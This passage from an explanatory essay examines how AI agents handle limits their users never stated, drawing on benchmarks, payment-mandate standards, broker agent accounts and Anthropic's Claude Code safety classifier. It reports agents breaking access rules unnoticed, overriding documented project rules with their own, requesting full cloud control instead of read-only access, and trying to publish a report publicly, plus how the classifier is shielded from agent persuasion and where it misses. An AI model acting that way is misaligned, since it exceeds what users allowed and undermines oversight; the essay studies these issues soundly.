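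The principal may not be able to tell from the finished work that the agent broke a rule. In one AM-Bench task, the agent writes a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve of these reports in two harnesses, six with complete instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve files were byte-for-byte identical, though the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs.

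A user who runs the job again and treats consistent results as a sign of reliability would notice a missing goal but not a missing constraint. A given model and harness completed the same task on all three attempts in 67.0% of cases when constraints were missing, compared with 68.0% when the instructions were complete and 3.6% when the goal was missing.

Cost is a slightly better clue. The agents processed about 29% more text, measured in tokens, when the constraints were missing, perhaps partly because they opened unnecessary material. But missing context increased token use by 55%, so a high bill doesn't show what is missing. Most users also have no run with complete instructions to compare it with.

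The violations appeared in the logs of the agents' actions. Huang and colleagues' program found them by comparing each log with a list of forbidden actions. A principal who left out a constraint because she took it for granted could probably write such a list afterwards. One who had never considered the constraint would have to read the log and recognize the problem herself.

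## Can an agent recover unstated limits by asking or inferring?

An agent can ask the principal about a possible limit, or it can try to infer one from the project's files, the records and the principal's past behavior. Questions take the principal's time, and inferences can be wrong. Either way, the agent first has to suspect that a limit has been left unstated. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely asked anything when a constraint was missing.

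### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. Let p be the chance that this would break a limit the principal never stated, H the harm if it does, and c the cost of a question in time and delay. The agent should ask when

p × H > c

If p is 2%, H is $5,000 and c is $10, the expected harm is $100, so the agent should ask. But if the agent misjudges p as 0.1%, it calculates an expected harm of $5 and goes ahead without asking. This saves $10, but the actual expected harm is still $100.

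The break-even chance of a breach is 0.2%, or one in 500, and an agent would learn only slowly from experience whether a task is above or below it. Even if the true chance is 2%, there is a 13% probability that 100 similar tasks will pass without a breach. The agent would need about 1,500 tasks without a breach to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 500, and somebody would have to notice every breach. A mistake about the harm would matter just as much, but an agent can often see that a deletion is permanent or a payment is large, while it has no such clue to what the principal left out.

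The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure for language models. The value of a question is

(expected value of the best action after the answer) − (expected value of the best action now)

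The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question is worth that burden, the agent acts without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses essentially the same test.

The fuller version corrects the simple rule by accounting for whether a question would reveal the limit and whether the agent has a safer way to act. If "is there anything I should avoid?" reveals the limit only one time in ten, the question is worth $10 instead of $100, which is no more than it costs. If the agent can move the files to an archive for $4 instead of deleting them, its best action without asking costs only $4, so a $10 question is no longer worthwhile.

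To get the probabilities, Dong and colleagues have the model list the user's possible wishes, estimate how likely each one is, and simulate the answers to each question. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. But in the guessing and diagnosis tasks, the agent chose from a complete list of 100 animals or 15 diseases. Nobody can give an agent a complete list of a principal's unstated limits, and under this rule an agent never asks about a limit it hasn't thought of.

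Agents don't seem to follow such a rule by default. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested asked questions only slightly more often when more was at stake. The software around the model, called the harness, mattered more. On the same tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of its runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

### What agents gain by asking

*Ambig-SWE* (ICLR 2026) measures how much coding agents benefit from a user's answers to their questions. Researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 real software issues, mainly by removing details such as code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full description. Agents required to ask questions resolved up to 74% more issues than the same models did with only the shortened descriptions. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%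 of the success rate it had when given full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

In a second experiment, each agent received either a short or a full description and could choose whether to ask questions. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the short descriptions. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on 18% and asked needlessly on only 3% of the full ones. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.5, made the right choice 84% of the time at its best, compared with 89% for Sonnet 4. The remaining models were much worse at telling short descriptions from full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama 3.1, under the same strong encouragement, asked on 93% of the full descriptions.

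These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later ones have had similar trouble. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models passed 75–89% of tasks when given complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. In the same study, a fairly small model trained with a reward for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions got better at both asking and completing tasks. The improvement carried over to other subjects, so training can improve a language model's judgment about when to ask.

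In Ambig-SWE, the missing information was mostly context that the agent needed to fix the software, and without it the agent often failed the tests. The 74% gain is therefore good evidence that asking helps when missing information blocks the work, but much weaker evidence that it helps with limits an agent can break while still completing the task.

### Does the omission change the outcome?

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort omissions by their effect on the result. They removed one or two pieces of information from a task, ran agents on the shortened version several times, and compared the final states. The table gives their counts for 233 shortened tasks in a simulated software company.

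| Class | Result of the repeated runs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | The agent never succeeded | 146 |
| Divergent | The agent succeeded in some runs, and the results varied | 54 |
| Benign | The agent always reached the same successful result | 15 |
| New task | The agent always completed the task as now written, which was no longer the original task | 18 |

Pu and colleagues discarded cases in which leaving out a detail turned the request into a new task. In one of their examples, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. The shortened request makes sense on its own, so an agent has no reason to ask about age. Excluding such cases is sensible in a test of whether agents notice gaps, but they are the cases most like the fund manager's missing $36 floor. On an ordinary day, her omission would count as benign, because the price would stay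 above $36 and the floor wouldn't affect the sale. If the price collapsed below $36, the same omission would create a new task, selling at any price, and the algorithm would complete it.

Asking helped a good deal with the omissions that remained. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete version, on 47% of the shortened versions, and on 78% of those when it could ask a simulated user questions. When the missing information was a constraint, such as a threshold or a filter, its success rate rose from 37% to 78%. Agents can therefore recover a missing constraint by asking, at least when leaving it out spoils the result and the user knows the answer.

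Pu and colleagues also varied how the agent's instructions described the user's availability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the instructions described a supervisor waiting beside it to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The smaller number of questions still produced about two thirds of the gain in completed steps.

Asking too many questions can waste time and do harm. In the example with $100 of expected harm, ten questions that cost $10 each cancel the benefit of asking. The principal may also stop reading the questions, as the trader at Citigroup did with most of the 711 warnings.

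### Asking about the right things

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents choose useful questions. Their 43 planning tasks include delivery routes, staff schedules and flight assignments. In each task, a user knows several facts that are missing from the records. Software calculates how much each fact matters by finding the plan with the smallest possible worst-case loss:

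regret = the minimum, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is false) and (loss if the fact is true)

If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask.

In a task with two vehicles, for example, the first has to be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40. The regret for the first deadline is 0.353, so even the safest plan could be 35% worse than the best one. The regret for the second deadline is zero because it doesn't change the best plan, even though it sounds just as important.

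How much one limit matters can also depend on the others. In the same task, a 25-minute cap on each ride has no effect by itself, but its regret rises to 0.141 once the other facts are known. An agent that checks possible limits one at a time could wrongly dismiss it.

The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. This small difference disappeared on most of the large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, its first plan was unworkable 58% of the time, the lowest rate of the four models. When the models were given every fact at the start, their first plans were unworkable in only 5–28% of tasks.

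The test is strict in that the user answers only questions about specific objects and won't respond to "any other constraints?" A real user might answer that question, although people recall their own wishes less easily than they recognize them.

Real users can also leave out facts the agent needs. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions, with the missing facts written in front of them. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left it out 7% of the time. The simulated users in Ambig-SWE and LHAW also had the missing information at hand, so those studies probably overstate how much an agent would learn from a busy person.

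### Interviews that follow a checklist

An interviewer with a good checklist can raise subjects that the principal has forgotten. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built OntoAgent, which interviews people about websites they want. It reads descriptions of other websites and arranges the topics in a three-level tree, from broad aspects such as interaction, content and style, to functions such as search, to details such as how to sort the results. During the interview, it repeatedly picks the most relevant open detail and skips the rest of a branch when the client doesn't need it.

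In 101 simulated interviews, OntoAgent uncovered 69% of the requirements that the client had not stated. The best earlier method found 52%, and GPT-5.1 with no special method found 13%. Adding the topic tree to GPT-5.1 raised its share to 41%.

Most of OntoAgent's lead over the best earlier method came from requirements about visual style, of which it found 55%, compared with 17% for the earlier method. The two methods were close on interaction (74% and 70%) and content (64% and 65%). An interviewer asking what a website should do may never ask how it should look unless something prompts them to. Unstated limits are easy to miss for the same reason, so a checklist might help with them too, but Jin and colleagues didn't test that.

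A checklist drawn from past projects covers only what people wrote down at the time. One built from ordinary sell orders might include a minimum price, since some clients set one, but would probably omit a limit that no client had ever needed. Interviews also take time. When six people with software backgrounds tried OntoAgent and three other interviewers, each session lasted about 20 minutes. That could be reasonable before a $12 million sale but would be too long for a small task like tidying a folder.

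### Treating the instruction as evidence

Some limits can be inferred without a question. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an AI system should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, which is that designers tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behavior in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

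P(wish | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | wish, original situation) × P(wish)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the chance that someone with this wish would have given this instruction in that situation, and the second is how likely the wish was before the agent saw the instruction.

Suppose the manager writes her sell order when the stock is at $40. Whether or not she has a $36 floor, she will probably get a good sale that morning if she leaves the price field blank. If managers with and without a floor are equally likely to leave it blank, the blank field doesn't change the chance that she has one. Someone who takes the order literally wrongly treats the blank as proof that she has no floor.

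The agent can't recover the $36 figure this way, but it can infer that an order written at $40 is poor evidence about a sale at $30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use such uncertainty to make an AI system cautious in unfamiliar situations, such as when a robot meets terrain its designer hadn't considered. But a manager who needs cash by Friday may not want the sale to pause, so the agent can instead use its uncertainty to decide when to ask. At $40, the next small sale is very unlikely to break a floor, but after an unexplained fall to $37, a question may be well worth $10.

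An agent can also infer what people value from the state of the world, an idea researchers developed soon after inverse reward design. People have usually been living or working in a place before an AI system arrives, so the things they have kept intact are evidence of what they value. Suppose the owner of a vase in a busy hallway has a 10% chance of knocking it over each day if they don't care about it, but always walks around it if they do. If the agent initially considers both possibilities equally likely, finding the vase intact after 30 days raises the probability that the owner cares about it to 96%.

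But if the vase had stood on a high shelf, it would have survived either way, and the chance would still be 50%. The manager's floor and the original photographs on a half-empty disk are like the vase on the shelf, because nothing has tested either limit. Studying the evidence more carefully doesn't help in such cases, so the agent has to ask or rely on what most people would want.

### Can agents find requirements in a project?

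A software project usually contains far more evidence of what the user wants than an order form does. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them.

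In arriving at the 52%, the annotators counted evidence that appeared during the work, including test results and errors, so agents may not have been able to infer all this at the start. The annotators also knew what the user eventually asked for, which may have made the clues look more obvious than they were. The remaining 48% couldn't reasonably be inferred even with the later evidence and hindsight.

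Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks in which the user doesn't know all the requirements. In their example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that customers' cards have usually been charged by the time the checkout times out, so a simple retry would charge them twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking her wouldn't help, and the agent has to find it in the records.

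Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the rest by reading files or running experiments. Liu and colleagues compared agents given complete instructions with agents given partial ones. They told some agents in the second group to treat the instructions as evidence, and others to follow them literally. The table shows results for four of the models on their first submission.

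| Model | Requirements met: literal | Requirements met: as evidence | Requirements met: complete instructions | Tasks fully correct: as evidence | Tasks fully correct: complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 78.1% |

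Across the eight frontier models, partial instructions reduced the share of fully correct tasks by 53 to 67 percentage points, even when the agents treated the instructions as evidence. These agents still met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents that followed the instructions literally, or roughly one to two more of the five. But the literal agents were told to infer nothing, so an ordinary agent would probably gain less from being told to treat instructions as evidence.

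The agents often had the evidence they needed but didn't use it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of the 100, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own. When three models made a plan first, none got more tasks fully correct, and two got fewer.

Agents did worse on the research tasks, where the unstated requirements included acceptable ranges, experimental controls and budgets. With partial instructions, the frontier models met 30–66% as many requirements as they did with complete instructions, compared with 56–81% on the software tasks. Breaking one of the research requirements doesn't produce an error, so the agent has to find the rule in the records. Breaking a limit on what an agent may do often produces no error either.

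The agents could submit their work up to four times, and after each failure the user described a visible problem, such as a customer who had paid twice. By the fourth submission, the best model got 62.5% of tasks fully correct. Such feedback helps when mistakes can be corrected, but it comes too late if an agent deletes the only copy of something in its first breach of a limit.

### Guessing what a particular person wants

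The evidence in a project can show what the work requires, but some limits depend on personal taste. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tests whether agents can learn 290 such preferences by watching what a person does. Someone who asks a household robot to prepare an apple may want it washed or cut, and may care where the robot puts it. The strongest models made almost no mistakes on some types of task when the preference was stated. They did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations, and they tended to fall back on what people generally want.

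General expectations can help an agent infer unstated limits. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter give the example of a user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and may still want emergency contacts to get through. Many people would want that exception, but someone who asked for silence might mean complete silence. An agent that guesses wrong can ignore a clear instruction in order to respect a limit the user doesn't have.

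In the tests of household preferences, agents did considerably better when they put the inferred preference into words before acting. A user can also correct a sentence such as "I'll let calls from your family through" before the agent does anything. But if the agent presents every guess for approval, the user again faces too many questions.

### Should principals simply write more?

A principal could avoid some of these difficulties by writing longer instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They varied which requirements the instructions mentioned and checked whether the models met them.

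For 41.1% of the requirements that the instructions didn't mention, the models still complied almost every time. They were best at guessing format requirements (70.7%) and much worse at guessing conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in certain situations. One example is a bad-weather warning in travel advice. A price floor is also conditional, because it matters only after the price has fallen.

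Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from instructions that developers already used, and the models met 65.2% of these without being told. So a longer instruction may mostly repeat what the model does by default and still omit unusual cases.

The models also followed longer lists of requirements less reliably. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the instructions. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, it would meet all 19 less than 5% of the time. Missing some requirements may be acceptable when they concern the style of a product description, but breaking one important limit can ruin a task.

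These models are now old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. The requirements were also about the content and style of text, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would break one of 19 prohibitions while using tools.

After model updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion of stated ones, showed a drop of more than 20% in how often the model met them. A user who relies on an agent to follow a limit without being told may therefore lose that limit after an update, even if the instructions stay the same.

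Yang and colleagues got better results by using software to test different combinations of requirements and drop those that didn't help. For Llama 3.3, this raised average performance by 3.8% and shortened the instructions by more than 40%. But the software needs a list of requirements and a way to check each one, so it can't help with a limit that nobody has thought of.

Huang and colleagues suggest that someone writing a single request start with the constraints: which data the agent may open, what it may do, and which changes need approval. They haven't tested this advice, but constraints are what their agents were least likely to ask about.

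## Which trading safeguards carry over to AI agents?

Caps on total size and checks by separate software carry over well from trading to AI agents. Required fields suit shopping better than office work, and stops that respond to changing conditions are still basic. The companies that build these safeguards don't present them as versions of trading controls, so most of the parallels here are inferred from how the products work.

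### Compulsory fields

A payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what an AI agent may buy and how much it may pay, is the closest thing the agent has to an order form. Google announced a standard for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

A user who is present at the checkout approves the final purchase herself, while one who will be away approves a mandate beforehand that sets conditions for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The agent must restate her request as it understands it before she confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. It then shops without her and signs a second mandate for the purchase it has chosen. Under AP2's *Agentic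 Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the companies that handle the sale and the payment must check that purchase against her conditions with conventional code, not a language model.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for an amount range, a total budget for repeated purchases, permitted payees, payment methods and dates. A companion mandate can list permitted shops and items. An amount range must include a maximum, but the user can leave out the range altogether, so a spending limit is optional, like the price limit on a sell order. The payments company Dakota has a stricter rule in its product. A user who adds a payee to an agent's list must also cap the agent's total spending or its number of payments, because otherwise each new payee would add a new budget.

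The mandate has no dedicated field for "close to the main stage." The item list identifies products by number, and the user can't list tickets that aren't on sale yet. AP2 lets the seller bring the user back when a request doesn't identify a specific product, and developers can define new conditions if they specify how software should evaluate them. But the agent drafts the mandate, and if neither the agent nor the user thinks of a condition, the user will sign the mandate without it.

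The fields can also cause mistakes. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and one of its examples uses 20000 for $200. But another example of the same field uses 100.50, and the example for the budget field, 1000.00, seems to be in dollars. A developer who copied a figure from one field to the other could set a limit 100 times too high or too low, as with the percentage fields in Interactive Brokers' two interfaces.

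### A spending limit is not a request for the best price

In AP2's sample purchase, the user lets the agent spend up to $200, and the agent buys a pair of sneakers for $199. The payment passes every check, and it would still pass if another shop sold the same sneakers for $120. AP2 has no standard field for instructing the agent to look for the lowest price.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how much this can matter. In its marketplace task, an AI buyer knows the most its user would pay, and an AI seller has a private minimum below that ceiling. The user wants to pay as little as possible. The seller always opens above the ceiling, so the buyer has to bargain. Its score is the share of the possible gain that it wins for the user:

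score = (ceiling − price) / (ceiling − seller's minimum)

A buying agent that accepts the first price below its ceiling respects the limit but gains almost nothing. If the buyer's ceiling is $100 and the seller's minimum is $60, a deal at $98 saves the buyer $2 of a possible $40, which is a score of 0.05. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on this measure. They almost always reached a deal, but all four scored at or near zero.

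The results show that an agent can respect a ceiling and still get a bad price, but they don't show that a missing instruction is the main cause. When Microsoft explicitly told the models to seek the best possible outcome for the user, GPT-5.4's marketplace score rose by only 0.12, or about $5 in the example, and GPT-4.1's barely changed. In roughly 90% of the marketplace tasks, the other three models negotiated diligently and still got a poor result. So these models were weak negotiators even when the user's goal was clear.

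A buying agent can also reveal its price ceiling to the seller. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models made opening offers that averaged 95.6% of their ceiling, and 62% of their opening messages revealed the ceiling or a budget. After training by trial and error, the average opening offer fell to 36.1% of the ceiling. AP2 offers some protection because the amount range goes to the companies that handle the payment, and a seller needn't see that range unless the seller processes its own payments. But the agent may still mention its ceiling while bargaining.

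The fund manager's $36 floor works better because she sells on an exchange. If buyers are offering $40, a sell order with a $36 limit trades at $40, and her broker owes her best execution. A shopping agent has neither protection, so its instructions need to state the aim as well as the limit. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, the buyer's instructions define its gain as the ceiling minus the price, and a separate rule forbids it to accept anything above the ceiling.

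### Caps and default limits at brokers

In 2026, brokers began to let AI agents trade for ordinary customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company made them available to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September. More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves. When Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its link to Claude in June, clients still approved every trade. By October, the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* described autonomous trading, in which eligible clients don't approve each order.

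Both brokers give the agent a separate account, which caps the total it can lose. At Interactive Brokers, the account holds only cash that the client transfers in, and the agent can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The bans on borrowing and short selling help enforce the cap, because both practices can lead to losses larger than the cash in the account. Like the limit on baskets that Citigroup's London desk lacked, the cap doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. But it is loose, since the agent can still lose all the money in the account.

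The cap covers only agents that use the official connection. Interactive Brokers warns that a client who links a browser-based agent gives it control of the whole account "without any controls or limits".

Customers can change some default limits but not others. Clients can't remove Interactive Brokers' restrictions on products. Robinhood customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and can review each trade before the agent places it. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes this review as on by default, whereas Roberts describes it as opt-in. The difference matters because many customers will presumably keep the initial setting.

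A price limit is still optional. Interactive Brokers lets the agents place market orders, and one of its suggested instructions is "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis." Like the stop-loss orders of May 2010, that instruction sets no minimum price.

To qualify for autonomous trading, a client must approve at least ten of the agent's trades, worth $100 or more each, over two weeks. This teaches the client how the agent behaves on ordinary days, but if a missing limit would matter on one trade in 1,000, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten will reveal it. Neither broker's product page includes figures on how often its safeguards have stopped an unwanted trade.

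### Checks outside the agent

Coding agents provide better evidence about independent checks. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code originally had to approve commands and file changes, which made each approval request a kind of soft block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably safe, but the company suspects that many users approved them by reflex, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed warnings.

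In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with a second language model, called a classifier, that reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasons, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. The check figure on the Citigroup trader's screen was not independent in this way. The classifier has more than twenty default rules that block actions such as mass deletion, switching off security logs and sending data to a service the user never named.

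To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, since the testers had no real projects to lose. The commands were also dangerous in almost any setting, so the experiment supports using a separate check against common dangers. It doesn't show whether a classifier can enforce an unusual limit that only the user knows about.

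A smaller test, using 52 real cases that Anthropic collected in which an agent went further than its user wanted, comes closer to answering that question. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated the instruction "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

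### The cost of limits that are too tight

Results from Anthropic's two-stage classifier show how a stricter check would raise more false alarms. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%.

Claude Code also stops and checks with the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions (20 ÷ 0.085), compared with about 5,000 with both stages. A single false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

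Users who find limits too tight will often remove them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The new mode ignores the broadest of these rules. It also refuses some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. These refusals stop the agent, but the user can still leave the mode or run the command herself.

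Approving every action becomes impractical as agents do more. Roberts reports that agents carry out nearly 30 million transactions a day on Robinhood. If the 150,000 accounts produced all of them, each account would have an average of about 200 a day, presumably including requests for data. At ten seconds per approval, a customer would spend more than half an hour a day approving transactions.

Approving plans may be a better use of the user's attention than approving single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. A short plan that lists the agent's intended limits would therefore be more likely to help users notice a missing limit than another approval button would.

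### Stops and reviews

A price limit on a sell order takes effect automatically when the market moves. Most stops for AI agents have narrower triggers. Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks depends on the agent's own behavior, and an AP2 mandate can expire at a set time. Neither is triggered by a change in the user's circumstances.

Some newer checks do depend on the state of the world. Claude Code's classifier checks whether there are unsaved changes to code before the agent runs a command that could discard them, and whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. The same command can therefore pass one day and fail the next, as a sale at the market price would if the stock fell below the manager's floor. But a developer had to anticipate each of these conditions.

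Stopping an agent doesn't always stop the actions it has already started. At Interactive Brokers, a client can revoke the agent's access at any time, but this doesn't cancel orders that are waiting or partly filled. Any that remain expire at the end of the trading day, but the client may need to cancel them separately to stop them sooner.

AP2 keeps signed mandates and receipts for later review. They show what the user approved and what the agent bought, which should help settle a dispute about a purchase that broke a stated condition. They are little help if the user complains that the agent should have known better, because the mandates contain only the conditions she signed.

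Microsoft's benchmark could help with such complaints because, besides the final price, it scores each of the agent's steps against what a competent representative would have done in the same position, such as gathering information first and opening with a favorable offer. This resembles a broker's duty of reasonable diligence, and it distinguishes careful work from luck. The price score is harder to use outside the laboratory because a real buyer doesn't know the seller's minimum price. Transaction cost analysis doesn't have this problem because the market price is public.

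### Developers' rules and brokers' duties

A broker has legal duties that fill some of the gaps in an order. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are the rules that developers publish for their own models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its rules, the Model Spec, cover underspecified instructions. When a model acts as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October 2025 version of the rules also lists staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" when it revised the rules in August 2026.

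Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, which it also uses to train its models. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* identifies Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the people who use those products. A business can therefore supply a limit that its users leave out, much as a broker can for its clients. But the business's wishes may differ from the user's, so the constitution has to help Claude decide how to serve both.

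OpenAI's approach is close to the law of agency, which also lets an agent fill in reasonable details. Anthropic's classifier is stricter and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier won't let it delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on her own machine. This standard would be exasperating in a human assistant, but it makes sense for a check whose mistakes usually require only one retry.

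The main difference is who enforces the rules. FINRA and the SEC can punish a broker that neglects its duties, while OpenAI and Anthropic write, interpret and revise their own rules. Even an agent that trades through a broker falls partly outside the broker's duties. Robinhood tells customers that it doesn't control, supervise or monitor the agents and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' orders. Best execution presumably still covers how well Robinhood carries out an order, but not whether the agent understood the customer. Roberts calls the legal liability unclear. FINRA has warned that agents may go beyond what a user intended and recommends that brokers track what agents do, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

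### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading controls work partly because an execution algorithm can do only a few things. It can send, change or cancel orders, and a broker's software can check the price and size of each one. A coding agent can run almost any command, and nobody can list all the harmful ones. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, which no standard instruction form would have covered.

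Trading also produces feedback within seconds. An execution algorithm can check the price after each child order. An office agent that deletes the wrong file may get no sign of trouble until somebody needs the file months later. Many office tasks also have no numerical measure of success, so neither the user nor a program can calculate how far the work is from what the user wanted.

Unlike participation algorithms, a language model can read messages and ask questions. If the fund manager had mentioned her $36 minimum in an e-mail, an AI agent with access to her messages could find it, put it in the price field and ask her to confirm it. The software would then apply the minimum even if the agent later lost track of it. Having an agent help fill in a fixed form seems more promising than relying on either the agent's judgment or the form alone.

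The same ability makes the agent easier to mislead. Other people's messages can influence a language model, but they can't change a participation algorithm's price limit. Microsoft tested agents with sellers and meeting organizers that tried to manipulate them. Some models got much worse meeting times for their users, while marketplace results stayed about as poor as before.

### An order ticket for a cloud bill

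Suppose a company spends $40,000 a month on rented computers and storage, and a manager tells an AI agent to "cut our cloud bill". The request has no target, deadline or limits. In the table, the request is rewritten using fields from an order ticket, with invented entries.

| Trading field | Entry for the cloud bill | What the entry still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Reduce the monthly bill by $8,000 | Savings that only move the cost to another budget or a later year |
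| Stock | Change test systems only | Live services that depend on a test system |
| Price limit | Customers' pages must still load within half a second | Weaker security, lost records or slower work for staff |
| Participation rate | Switch off at most 5% of the servers a day | Which servers matter most |
| Maximum order size | Ask before any step that affects more than ten servers | Small steps that add up to a large one |
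| End time | Finish by the 30th | Servers that the company needs only after that date |
| Completion option | If the target is out of reach, stop and report | How much risk the remaining savings would justify |
| Stop condition | Pause if errors rise 20% above normal | Damage that causes no errors |

The ticket clearly improves on the original request because the agent can no longer save money by switching off the company's website, and the manager had to decide how much saving was enough. She could also have the agent draft the entries for her to correct, which would probably be easier than thinking of them herself.

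The entries protect the company only if something outside the agent enforces them. The company can give the agent an account that can't change live systems, and a separate program can count the servers the agent switches off. Setting up that account needs care. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to arrange read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it.

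Tight limits cost money here too. If the agent can save only $3,000 a month on the test systems, it will fall $5,000 a month short of the target, or $60,000 over a year. The manager might then let it change some live systems, but only in ways she can reverse. Switching off a server while keeping its data saves less than deleting both, but it gives people time to notice a mistake.

Some gaps in the table would remain however carefully she filled it in. Suppose a test server prepares the company's tax figures once every 90 days and is otherwise idle. An agent that checks the last 30 days of use has a two-in-three chance of seeing no activity. Switching the server off would break none of the limits on the ticket and cause no errors until the next tax run. If the agent checked a full year, it would find four short bursts of activity and could ask the manager what they were for.
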